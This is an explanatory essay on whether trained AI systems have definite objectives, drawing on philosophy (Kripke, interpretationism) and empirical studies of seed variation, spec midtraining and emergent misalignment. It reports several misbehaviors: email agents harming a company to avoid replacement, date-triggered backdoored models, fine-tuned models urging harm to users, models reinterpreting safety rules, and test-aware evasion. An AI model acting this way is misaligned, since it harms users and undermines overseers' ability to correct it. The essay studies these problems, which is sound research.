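Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that, for people, the sensible account is also much longer than the silly ones, though their argument is mostly qualitative. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to specify how much of each offer came from wanting the thing and how much from the irrelevant number, and the policy doesn't contain that information. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. If specifying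 all this took 200 bits on top of the policy's 1,000, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would favor the indifferent planner by a factor of about 2^180.

Like every comparison of description lengths, this one depends on the language the descriptions are written in. Mindermann and Armstrong require that the basic operations, such as flipping a sign, have short programs, which excludes languages designed to give the correct pair a one-character name.

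The conjecture about people may not hold for a simple trained agent. The shortest description of a coin-seeking policy is probably something like "take the shortest route to the coin", which already describes a rational planner with a reward for coins. The indifferent planner would need the same description plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The rational planner and its reward would therefore have the shorter description, but only by a few bits, and a different description language could reverse the order. A large model with thousands of quirks may be closer to the human case.

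The tie between a reward and its opposite applies fully to networks. The inductive biases of training cannot break it, because they favor some functions over others and all the pairs in the table compute the same function.

### What an observer has to add

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They compare this with David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

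Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose rationally. This often works, but someone who fails to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail. Skalse and colleagues were able to narrow down an agent's reward by assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. That assumption is also normative, because it sets how good the planner is before anyone has looked at the behavior.

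Normative assumptions can be modest if the observer can see more than behavior. In an appendix, the two researchers imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting as if his were better, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judges from his behavior that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, and her call fits both. If we could read the program she was running, we could tell which reward she was pursuing. If the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behavior and calls when the chance is *below* one half, she wants to lose to Bob.

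This works only if the quantity labeled "chance of winning" really is the chance of winning, and researchers face the same difficulty when they label features inside a network. Still, it shows the limit of the planner-reward result. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that behavior alone does not determine an objective. Concluding that there is no definite objective also requires assuming, as Quine did about meaning, that behavior is the only evidence.

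### Quus and grue

Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules, published in 1982 as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, does not make that assumption. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, a person has done many sums, but never with a number larger than 56. They are then asked for 68 + 57 and answer 125. A skeptic says the answer should be 5, and suggests that by "plus" they have always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both plus and quus.

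Kripke's skeptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that the person remembers their past perfectly. He asks what fact about the person made it true that they meant plus. It can be any fact, including one about what went on in their mind, but it must also show why they ought to answer 125. The skeptic argues that no fact does both.

Nelson Goodman's older puzzle concerns predictions. Call a thing *grue* if someone examined it before a certain date and found it green, or if nobody examined it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Yablo (2011) compares the puzzles in the lecture notes *The Kripkenstein Paradox*. Hume asked why a pattern should continue, Goodman asked which pattern we should expect to continue, and Kripke asked what makes a word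 stand for one pattern and not the other.

Part of this applies directly to trained networks. If we train a network on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, plus and quus agree on all of its training data. An objective can have the same form as grue, for example "get the coin until 2030 and then avoid it". Researchers have trained language models to misbehave after a certain date, so networks can learn policies like this.

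Another part of the skeptic's argument doesn't carry over to trained networks. A person who answers 125 today hasn't refuted the skeptic, who was asking what they meant yesterday. But a developer can save a copy of a network at the end of training and ask that same copy for 68 + 57 next year. If the copy answers 125, the network was not computing quus when training ended. Other rivals differ from plus only for larger numbers, but the developer can test those too, up to the largest numbers the network can take in.

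Inductive bias also gives a practical answer to Goodman that was not available for words. Quus is addition with an extra clause, and a network whose design favors short descriptions will usually leave out the clause, so there is reason to expect it to answer 125 to 68 + 57. This helps predict which function the network will learn, but Kripke asked what makes an answer a correct or incorrect application of the rule.

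A similar question arises for networks once they make mistakes. Suppose the saved copy answers 115 because it added 8 and 7, wrote down the 5, did not carry the 1, and then added 6 and 5. Either it is adding and made a mistake, or it is correctly following a rule that has no carrying. We can check its answers to every other sum, but we need a standard to decide which answers are mistakes, and the list of answers doesn't contain one. The agent at the bend raises the same problem.

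Kripke's Wittgenstein settles for a *skeptical solution*, which gives up the search for a fact that fixes meaning and describes how people use the word "meaning". We say that someone means plus when their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct a person who keeps answering 5 to 68 + 57. On this view, talk of correct use requires only this practice. The natural way to correct a network is to train it more. That changes the weights, so the developers have created the resulting agreement, and it is not evidence about the network they had before.

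The puzzle applies to objectives as well as words because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, it also concerns the contents of attitudes, which include desires. The two most widely discussed direct answers are that the missing fact is found in dispositions, and that meaning something is a basic state that doesn't consist of anything simpler. The second may be true of people, but it gives a researcher nothing to look for in a network.

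### Goals as the best explanation of behavior

*Interpretationism* comes closest to an explicit claim that some systems have no definite goal. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In the passages that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes, and Dennett writes that a system whose behavior we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

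Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, its *power* (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently) and its *tractability* (how easy it is to work out what it predicts). "The apple fell because it wanted to" is tractable but has no power, since nobody can say independently when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" predicts that she won't want more after several cups but may want some tomorrow. Physics would be more accurate, but nobody can use it to predict when a friend will want coffee. So on this view people have desires and apples don't. People can be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, an early chatbot, might have sworn that it had beliefs, but treating it as a lookup table explains more of what it did, including its mistakes.

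The agent in the corridors shows how this works for objectives. It goes for the coin when the walls are gray, goes right when they are white, and wanders in long corridors. Suppose we test it in 100 corridors with the coin always at the left end. Of these, 45 are short and gray, 45 are short and white, and 10 are long.

| Explanation | Rounds it predicts correctly | How easy it is to use |
|---|---|---|
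| It wants the coin | 45 | Very easy |
| It wants to reach the right end | 45 | Very easy |
| It wants the coin between gray walls and the right end between white ones | 90 | Easy |
| A list of its moves in every corridor | 100 | Useless for a corridor not on the list |

The first two explanations tie, but the third, that the agent's goal depends on the color of the walls, beats them both. So an interpretationist should not conclude that there is no fact about what the agent wants. If we found no pattern, no explanation in terms of goals would do well, and the agent would have no objective. If two explanations tied and nothing beat them, the agent would have a goal in a limited sense, but there would be no fact about which description of it was correct.

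Interpretationism also has a reply to Mindermann and Armstrong. It holds that interpreting a system means looking for the beliefs and desires that make its behavior most rational. This rules out the anti-rational planner, because an interpretation on which an agent always hates what it seeks is bad by definition. Interpretationists make rationality part of what it is to have a goal, whereas Mindermann and Armstrong would have to add it as an assumption.

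Assuming that a system is rational doesn't always settle what it wants, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behavior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives an example in a footnote. A system loses reward because it declines to pass a faulty test by writing the expected answer straight into a program. Training might then make it want to cheat on tests, or it might leave the system wanting to please the developers but believing that they want it to cheat. If the developers could convince the system that they don't want it to cheat, the two explanations would predict different behavior. But if nothing could ever convince it, everything it does would fit both explanations. An interpreter could object that an unshakable belief isn't very rational, but people have stubborn beliefs too, and it's unclear how much irrationality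 is too much.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies this old problem to *propositional interpretability*, a research program proposed by the philosopher David Chalmers. The program aims to find out what an AI system believes, wants and intends, as opposed to which of its parts are active. One of its guiding aims is *thought logging*, which would translate a system's internal processes into a running list of its attitudes, such as "believes the coin is on the right" and "wants the coin". The abstract argues that several incompatible lists may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, even for an ideally rational system. The log would then depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract offers two ways out, which are to give up interpretationism or to justify constraints strict enough to leave a single list.

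The abstract moves from the claim that the evidence underdetermines a system's attitudes to the claim that there may be no single correct list of them. For most subjects this inference would be a mistake. A shopper's bag has definite contents even if the total price doesn't reveal them. The inference is valid only for interpretationists, who hold that a system has an attitude only because the best interpretation of it includes that attitude. Someone who holds the structural view, that a goal is a representation that drives action, can say that the correct list exists and the interpreter hasn't found it.

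Interpretationists also accept that whether a system has attitudes at all can be a matter of degree. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a language model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model's later answers include that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. The training data and weights could explain these answers, but "it believes that Lu is a professor" is a far easier explanation to use and still mostly accurate. The model may even make up that Lu teaches at Harvard and still count as believing it, if it goes on to put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu contradicted each other badly enough, the belief would explain nothing, and if this happened on every subject, interpretationists would say that the model had no beliefs. The same test would apply to aims. A model that pursued something different whenever someone reworded a request would have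 no objective, however capable it was. Whether a model behaves this way is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from model to model.

### The policy is already settled

Someone might object that a trained system's behavior is already settled. Once developers stop adjusting a network's weights, it assigns the same probabilities to its possible outputs whenever it gets the same input. What it would do in a corridor with white walls, a bend and two coins is therefore fixed, even if nobody ever builds one. All that remains open is how to describe this behavior in terms of goals, and anyone worried about what the system will do can leave that question to philosophers.

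This reply is right about the policy, and it rules out the idea that a frozen network might be undecided the way a person is before making a choice. Any policy can be described in terms of goals, and even a brick has a behavioral objective, but such a description may only restate the policy. It is more useful to ask whether a shorter description fits the policy nearly as well.

The description matters more than the objection implies, because nobody can check the model's response to every input. A language model that reads prompts of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible prompts. Its response to each is settled, but developers will see only a tiny fraction of these responses. To predict the rest, they need a general account of what the model does, and "it is trying to bring about X" is one of the few accounts that apply far beyond the tested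 cases. If no account of that form fits, the policy is still definite but much harder to predict.

Some philosophers go further and identify desires with dispositions. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines belief similarly, in terms of desires. Because each definition depends on the other, a complete list of dispositions may still fit more than one combination of beliefs and desires, as with the agent that may go right only because it expects the coin there.

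Kripke made two objections to explaining meaning by dispositions, and both have counterparts for networks. One is that dispositions are finite. A person who means addition by "plus" means a function that covers numbers too long to read in a lifetime, but they have no disposition to give the right answer to those sums. A network's dispositions are finite too, because it has a longest input. This matters little in practice, since nobody needs to know what a system would do with an input it can't receive.

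The other, more serious complaint is about error. People are disposed to make certain mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If meaning were just what one is disposed to answer, someone who regularly forgot to carry would mean some function other than plus, and would never be wrong. The natural fix is to ask what the person *would* answer with unlimited time and without slips. Yablo asks how we would choose between two idealized versions of a person that gave different answers. For the agent at the bend, one idealization adds the ability to step down, and the improved agent walks to the right end. Another leaves the agent unchanged on the ground that it was already doing perfectly well at stepping right. Choosing between them means deciding which of the agent's actions were mistakes, so Kripke's problem leads to the same gap that Mindermann and Armstrong found in splitting behavior into a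 planner and a reward.

*Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* defends dispositions to try to close the gap. It treats a disposition as a real state responsible for a person's answers, not as the list of those answers. In the same way, a glass's fragility is something about the glass, not the list of occasions on which it would break. On this account, a slip happens when something else interferes with the state. The remaining difficulty is to identify the state without defining it as whatever gives the right answers.

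Researchers can look for such a state in a network. Suppose the network that answered 115 contains a component that carries digits correctly in most sums, but another component overrode it this time. It would then be fair to say that the network was adding and slipped. If it contains no such component, 115 was not a slip. The dispositional reply, developed this way, becomes the structural view and has the same limits. For example, a network with a half-formed carrying component that works for some digits and not others might fit neither description.

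An objective can also leave the choice of action open in some situations, even though the policy produces an action in all of them. "Get the coin" favors no action in a corridor with no coin. A more worrying example is a fitness-seeker, which aims at reward, in a setting where no one is scoring it. Mallen and Shlegeris guess that it would act as if it might still be in training, but its objective would not determine that behavior.

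### Objectives that form after training

Many systems keep changing after their initial training, contrary to the assumption made so far. Some keep notes between tasks, some read what other copies have written, and developers often train a deployed system further. In these cases the objective may not yet be determined, because the events that will shape it haven't happened.

Suppose developers give the gray-and-white agent a notebook that lasts from one round to the next. If the notebook is empty, the agent follows its old habits and writes down what it did, either "went for the coin" or "went to the right end". In later rounds it reads the note and does the same again, whatever the color of the walls. A copy that starts in a gray corridor will therefore always go for coins, while a copy with identical weights that starts in a white corridor will always go right. Each copy now has a simpler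 and more consistent objective than training gave it, and the two objectives are different.

The weights determine how the agent would respond to every possible note, so a defender of dispositions can answer that they settled all of this in advance. But the weights don't determine which note the agent will find. The agent may therefore have no definite objective yet, just as a child who would learn whatever language the people nearby speak doesn't already speak one.

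Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their behavioral selection model largely leaves such processes out. They discuss a memory store that every running copy of a system can read and add to. The notes affect behavior, so notes that get copied and followed spread, much as ideas do in a human culture. They think such pressures help explain why Grok, xAI's chatbot, took on a "MechaHitler" persona. Some people worry that these processes would favor schemers, because a system with long-term aims has the most reason to influence its successors' aims. Mallen and Shlegeris call current discussion of the subject quite speculative.

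Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum where the post appeared, made a related criticism. He found the model useful but thought it lacked *reflection*, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. A system that can examine its own conflicting habits might decide which of them to keep. Commenters on the post suggested that a system that behaves well because of many small habits might go on following them in deployment, or it might think them over, turn them into a consistent set of values, and end up with aims that nobody had trained. The selection argument is little help in predicting such aims, since it ranks motivations by how well they did in training, and these aims didn't exist during training.

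Mallen accepted the criticism in the follow-up post of May 2026 and said that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He compared AI systems with people, who get much of their motivation from culture rather than from what natural selection favored in their ancestors. He expected the same of AI systems once they are stable enough to take part in such a process, and thought that their motivations would probably change during deployment as they gained better memory, communication between copies, and control over their own learning. He thought the systems of the time were not yet stable enough, because their errors tended to accumulate over very long stretches of text instead of getting corrected.

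No experiment comparable to those on inductive bias supports any of this. Even if the process turns out to be weak, though, it has a consequence for testing. When a commenter asked how the selection model handles systems that keep learning after release, the answer was to pick a particular moment in deployment and ask which motivations have influence at that moment. A test run before release, with an empty notebook, examines the agent only as it is before it has written any notes.

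## Whether identical training data produce identical objectives

The two copies with notebooks had the same weights at release and diverged later. Developers can look for such differences earlier by training a system twice on the same data. If the data fixed the objective, both runs should behave alike in new situations as well as in training. Different behavior doesn't prove different objectives, since one run may be more skilled or have other beliefs. But when repeated runs behave very differently in new situations, something besides the data must have determined that behavior.

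### A hundred copies of BERT

The two main sources of chance in training are the random starting values of some parameters and the random order of the examples. A number called the *random seed* determines both, so changing only the seed repeats the training with everything else held constant.

Researchers first saw such runs diverge on small artificial tasks. In a 2018 experiment, fifty copies of a network all scored above 99 percent on familiar examples of a symbol-replacement task, but their scores on one set of unfamiliar examples ranged from near 0 to over 90 percent. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked for the same effect in ordinary language. They *fine-tuned* the language model BERT 100 times, meaning that they trained it further on a narrower set of examples, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began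 from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final part that outputs the answer.

On new examples of the same kind, the 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two of them gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. It works well on the training data but fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models got between 0 and 66.2 percent of pairs like this right, while guessing would get 50 percent. Their scores were fairly consistent on most other kinds of test sentence, so the seed mattered mainly where the training data gave little evidence about which rule was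 right.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who tested which of the 100 models they could turn into one another by gradually changing the parameters without ruining performance along the way. The models fell into two groups, essentially the same as the groups that did well and badly on the shortcut test. The two groups were in separate regions of parameter space, so the models that relied on the shortcut had not just learned a weaker version of what the others learned.

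D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in systems of the kind that companies and hospitals use. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. The mistakes of these models vary from run to run, whereas a conflict between the training data and the intended task should lead every run to make the same mistake. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, for example, so the best predictor on pictures of these lesions has to use the ink.

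The image experiments used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch and 30 BiT networks fine-tuned from one starting point, which had been pretrained on a much larger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
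| Heavily altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Two ResNets that score the same on ordinary photographs can easily differ by three points on pixelated ones, and the ordinary score barely predicts which will do better. Starting from a better-trained model greatly improved BiT's accuracy, but its runs still varied far more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

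D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in models that detect eye disease in retinal images, when the images came from a type of camera not used in training. They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The resulting models performed about equally well on the tasks but differed greatly in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

These models are classifiers, which have rules for sorting inputs more than they have aims. Still, the runs show that the same data and even the same starting model can lead to different behavior off-distribution. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret because it can come from a bias that every run shares. In Cotra's example, the network always sorted by color, although its labels fitted shape just as well. This bias toward color would produce the same result each time the experiment was repeated with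 new seeds.

Later language models have shown both consistency and variation across training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models five times with different seeds and scored how harmful their answers were. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

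### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a difference between training runs. Some AI companies write a *model spec* or constitution, a document that describes how their models should behave, and then fine-tune on example conversations that follow it. Li and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, suspected that a model could learn something other than the intended lesson from these examples. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called *midtraining*, in which a model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec.

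In their first experiment, the example conversations expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes fit a general liking for affordable things, a liking for things associated with America, or just a liking for certain cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the tastes by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, and trained each on documents about a different spec. They then gave both copies identical fine-tuning on the cheese conversations.

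The tests covered subjects that the cheese conversations never mentioned. The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transportation and fashion. The copy with the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Since the documents described the values outright, the models might have acquired them from the documents alone. To check this, the researchers trained other copies on the same documents and then on general instruction data that didn't involve cheese. These copies showed the values on new subjects less than the copies trained on both the documents and the cheese data. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds.

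Bayes' rule suggests why the cheese conversations helped, even though they favored neither value over the other. Suppose that after the affordability documents, the model has a 20 percent chance of favoring affordable things in general, a 1 percent chance of favoring American things in general, and a 79 percent chance of having no general taste (all the figures here are invented). Each cheese preference has probability 0.9 under either general taste and 0.5 under no general taste. After ten cheese preferences, the three probabilities are about 94, 5 and 1 percent. The odds of affordability over America are still 20 to 1, but the probability of some general taste has risen from 21 to 99 percent. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows how data that favor neither of two values can still strengthen whichever is already more probable.

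Li and colleagues call the cheese experiment a toy demonstration. It measures which options a small model picks, and those choices could result from a broad habit of choosing the cheaper option, without an internally represented goal. The two copies also read different documents between identical pretraining and identical fine-tuning, so their full training histories differed. The experiment therefore shows that a developer could not have predicted from the fine-tuning data alone which value the model would show.

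The researchers next tried the method on a safety problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers from its surroundings that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can undermine good judgment and why reasoning that the ends justify the means can fail, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single exchanges, far simpler than the agent's work.

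Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without midtraining, on conversations that included written-out reasoning, gave rates of 48 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and 14 percent in Qwen3-32B. The rates are again averages over four seeds.

Midtraining made the most difference when fine-tuning examples were scarce. The fine-tuning data ranged from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, while the midtraining documents stayed at 41 million tokens. On Qwen2.5-32B, midtraining gave comparable results with about 40 times fewer examples. On Qwen3-32B, models that had only fine-tuning with written-out reasoning caught up when data were plentiful, and both rates approached zero. This comparison used one seed, and scores near zero could hide remaining differences, but it suggests that enough later data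 can make up for a less favorable start.

Another comparison trained models on three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with the bare rules, 12 percent with the subrules and 2 percent with the reasons. A rule can fit several purposes, and a model trained only on the rule can act on the wrong one.

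The cheese and email experiments also differ in when the models were trained on the documents. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, midtraining normally comes before a model has any training as an assistant, as it did in the cheese experiments. The email experiments used models that already had that training, to see whether the method would help with production models. A commenter thought the order mattered a great deal, because a model that already has some concept of itself might take the documents as a description of how its developers want it to appear, and temporarily pretend to match it.

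### Stories about AI, followed by reasoning training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the many stories about dangerous AI in ordinary pretraining text teach models to behave dangerously. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

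In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which a fictional AI behaved well, a second trained on the same number in which it behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training, to make the documents' effect easier to isolate.

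The documents mattered more on tests that resembled them more closely. On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the copy trained on stories of good behavior did best and the copy trained on stories of bad behavior did worst, as expected, although the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The gaps were smaller still on questions from a textbook on AI safety. The two copies trained on stories scored about the same on five of seven tests of ordinary chat behavior. On the other two, the copy trained on stories of good behavior did better on a blackmail scenario, and the copy trained on stories of bad behavior did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

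Models trained on either kind of story scored at least as well on the chat tests as models trained without stories. OpenAI suggests that the stories may have made alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaved. On tests very different from the stories, reasoning training affected scores more than the stories did. Scores on all but one of the chat tests also improved as reasoning training went on.

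| | Cheese experiment | Email-agent experiment | OpenAI's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1-8B, pretraining only | Qwen models already trained as assistants | o4-mini-sized, pretraining only |
| Documents | A spec and the reasons behind it | A spec and the reasons behind it | Fiction, news and articles about AIs that behave well or badly |
| Training afterward | The cheese preferences that the spec explains | Conversations that follow the spec | Mathematics, coding and question answering |
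| Far from the training data | Each copy shows the value from its own spec | Harmful actions fall to 5 and 7 percent | No significant average difference on agent tasks |

The two teams' models received different training after the documents, which may explain why the results look contradictory. The Anthropic team's models trained on examples of the behavior that the documents explained. OpenAI's models trained on mathematics and code, which neither strengthened nor contradicted the stories. The Anthropic arm closest to OpenAI's setup, which had midtraining but no matching examples, also did worse.

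OpenAI's experiment is therefore good evidence that stories alone have little lasting effect on a model that then goes through extensive reasoning training. It doesn't test whether explanations followed by matching examples would have a lasting effect. The Anthropic experiments show that explanations can steer later fine-tuning, but their models did not then go through anything like OpenAI's reinforcement learning. OpenAI also raises the possibility that such documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested, which could lower the rate of harmful actions in an artificial scenario without changing the objective. This concern applies equally to the email agent.

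### Narrow training that changes broad behavior

In the cheese experiment, researchers decided in advance which general value the narrow data would teach, but in other experiments narrow data caused a general change that researchers did not expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*, and other researchers have since produced it in many models using incorrect advice, rewards for cheating on tasks, and even examples that look harmless individually.

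The insecure code examples are ambiguous in the same way as the coin at the right end of the corridor. Every training example fits both "write code with security flaws" and "harm the user", and the second objective spread to conversations about other topics.

Models that become misaligned in this way can misbehave differently from one another. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen data sets and tested them on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior could have very different mixtures of the eight kinds. For twelve of the data sets, they also fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers, which had almost no effect, so the bad answers were responsible. They trained each combination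 with only one seed, so some of the differences in the mixtures may be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about why the misbehavior spreads. Some attribute it to a misaligned character already represented in the model, others to the intentions that the data imply, and others to properties of the training process. Several papers from 2026 address the more tractable question of whether one could predict the spread from the model's state before fine-tuning.

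Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded the internal activity of several models as they processed 822 questions from real users and the fine-tuning prompts, then measured how far each question lay from the average fine-tuning prompt. After fine-tuning, questions that had been closer produced more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each network. In this account, the effects of training on bad medical advice spread most to questions that the original model already represented as similar to requests for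 medical advice.

Rewriting the fine-tuning data in another format while keeping the content also cut the rate of emergent misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. For example, a question about blood donation with a bad answer became a programming exercise containing the same bad advice. A network can therefore learn rather different things from two data sets that a person would say teach the same lesson.

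A model's activity before fine-tuning only partly predicts how well aligned its answers will be afterward. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a simple predictor to estimate from that activity how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be. It explained between 20 and 50 percent of the variation across questions. The researchers note that if the starting model alone determined the scores, fine-tuning it on different narrow data sets would give nearly identical scores for each question, which it did not.

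To see whether the fine-tuning could have turned out differently, they also trained one model on the same risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the updates. No run learned the advice equally well while staying substantially better aligned. BERT's training could reach two separate solutions, and changing the seed was enough to change which one it reached. Here, changing the schedule made almost no difference, although the researchers tried this on only one combination of model and data.

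Sometimes the spread is regular enough to fit a formula. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others. They converted each rate p into Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, and a rate of 84 percent becomes about 1. The converted rates then lay close to a straight line:

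Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 31 percent of the time. If its rate on medicine rose to 84 percent, its rate on repairs would rise to 50 percent. The constants depend on the two subjects, but for a given pair they were similar across all five models, so the researchers could estimate the rates for a model they had left out when fitting the line. In these tests, the predictions explained a median of 67 percent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 percent for excessive flattery. Exceptions included one pair of subjects for which the slope β was 0.16 for the model OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

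Common ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly changed the slope, because they reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect. For a model trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when it updated only the last three. Both runs used the same data, so the difference came from which layers were trained. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

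Training on good values also generalizes unevenly. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then put the models in situations where two values conflict and measured how training on one value had changed adherence to each of the others. If training on another value raised how often a model acted on honesty from 60 to 70 percent of the relevant situations, it closed a quarter of the gap to 100 percent, and the score was 0.25.

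Before any of this training, the researchers tried to predict the pattern of scores. Predictions based on how similar the values' written descriptions were had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the scores. Comparing a model's internal activity in responses that supported or opposed each value gave 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for predictions of this type. Similarity in English is therefore a poor guide to what a network treats as similar. The internal patterns of similarity between values were much alike in all four base models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. Models from different developers may thus generalize from the same value in much the same way, although a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the pattern of scores unexplained.

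### The same answers under a different instruction

Developers can also change what a model learns by keeping the training answers the same and changing the instruction before them. Suppose a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that contain bad medical advice. One run uses the questions and answers as they are, and another adds an instruction before each question telling the model to give bad advice. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the second model shows the unwanted trait less when both are tested without the instruction.

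The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes much of the change unnecessary. Fine-tuning pushes a model to make the training answer more probable, and the push is weaker when the answer is already probable. In the simplest case, the push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. If the model would give the bad answer 1 percent of the time without the instruction and 90 percent of the time with it (invented figures), then 1 − p is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Because the model already gives bad advice when told to, it can fit the training answers without becoming a bad adviser in general.

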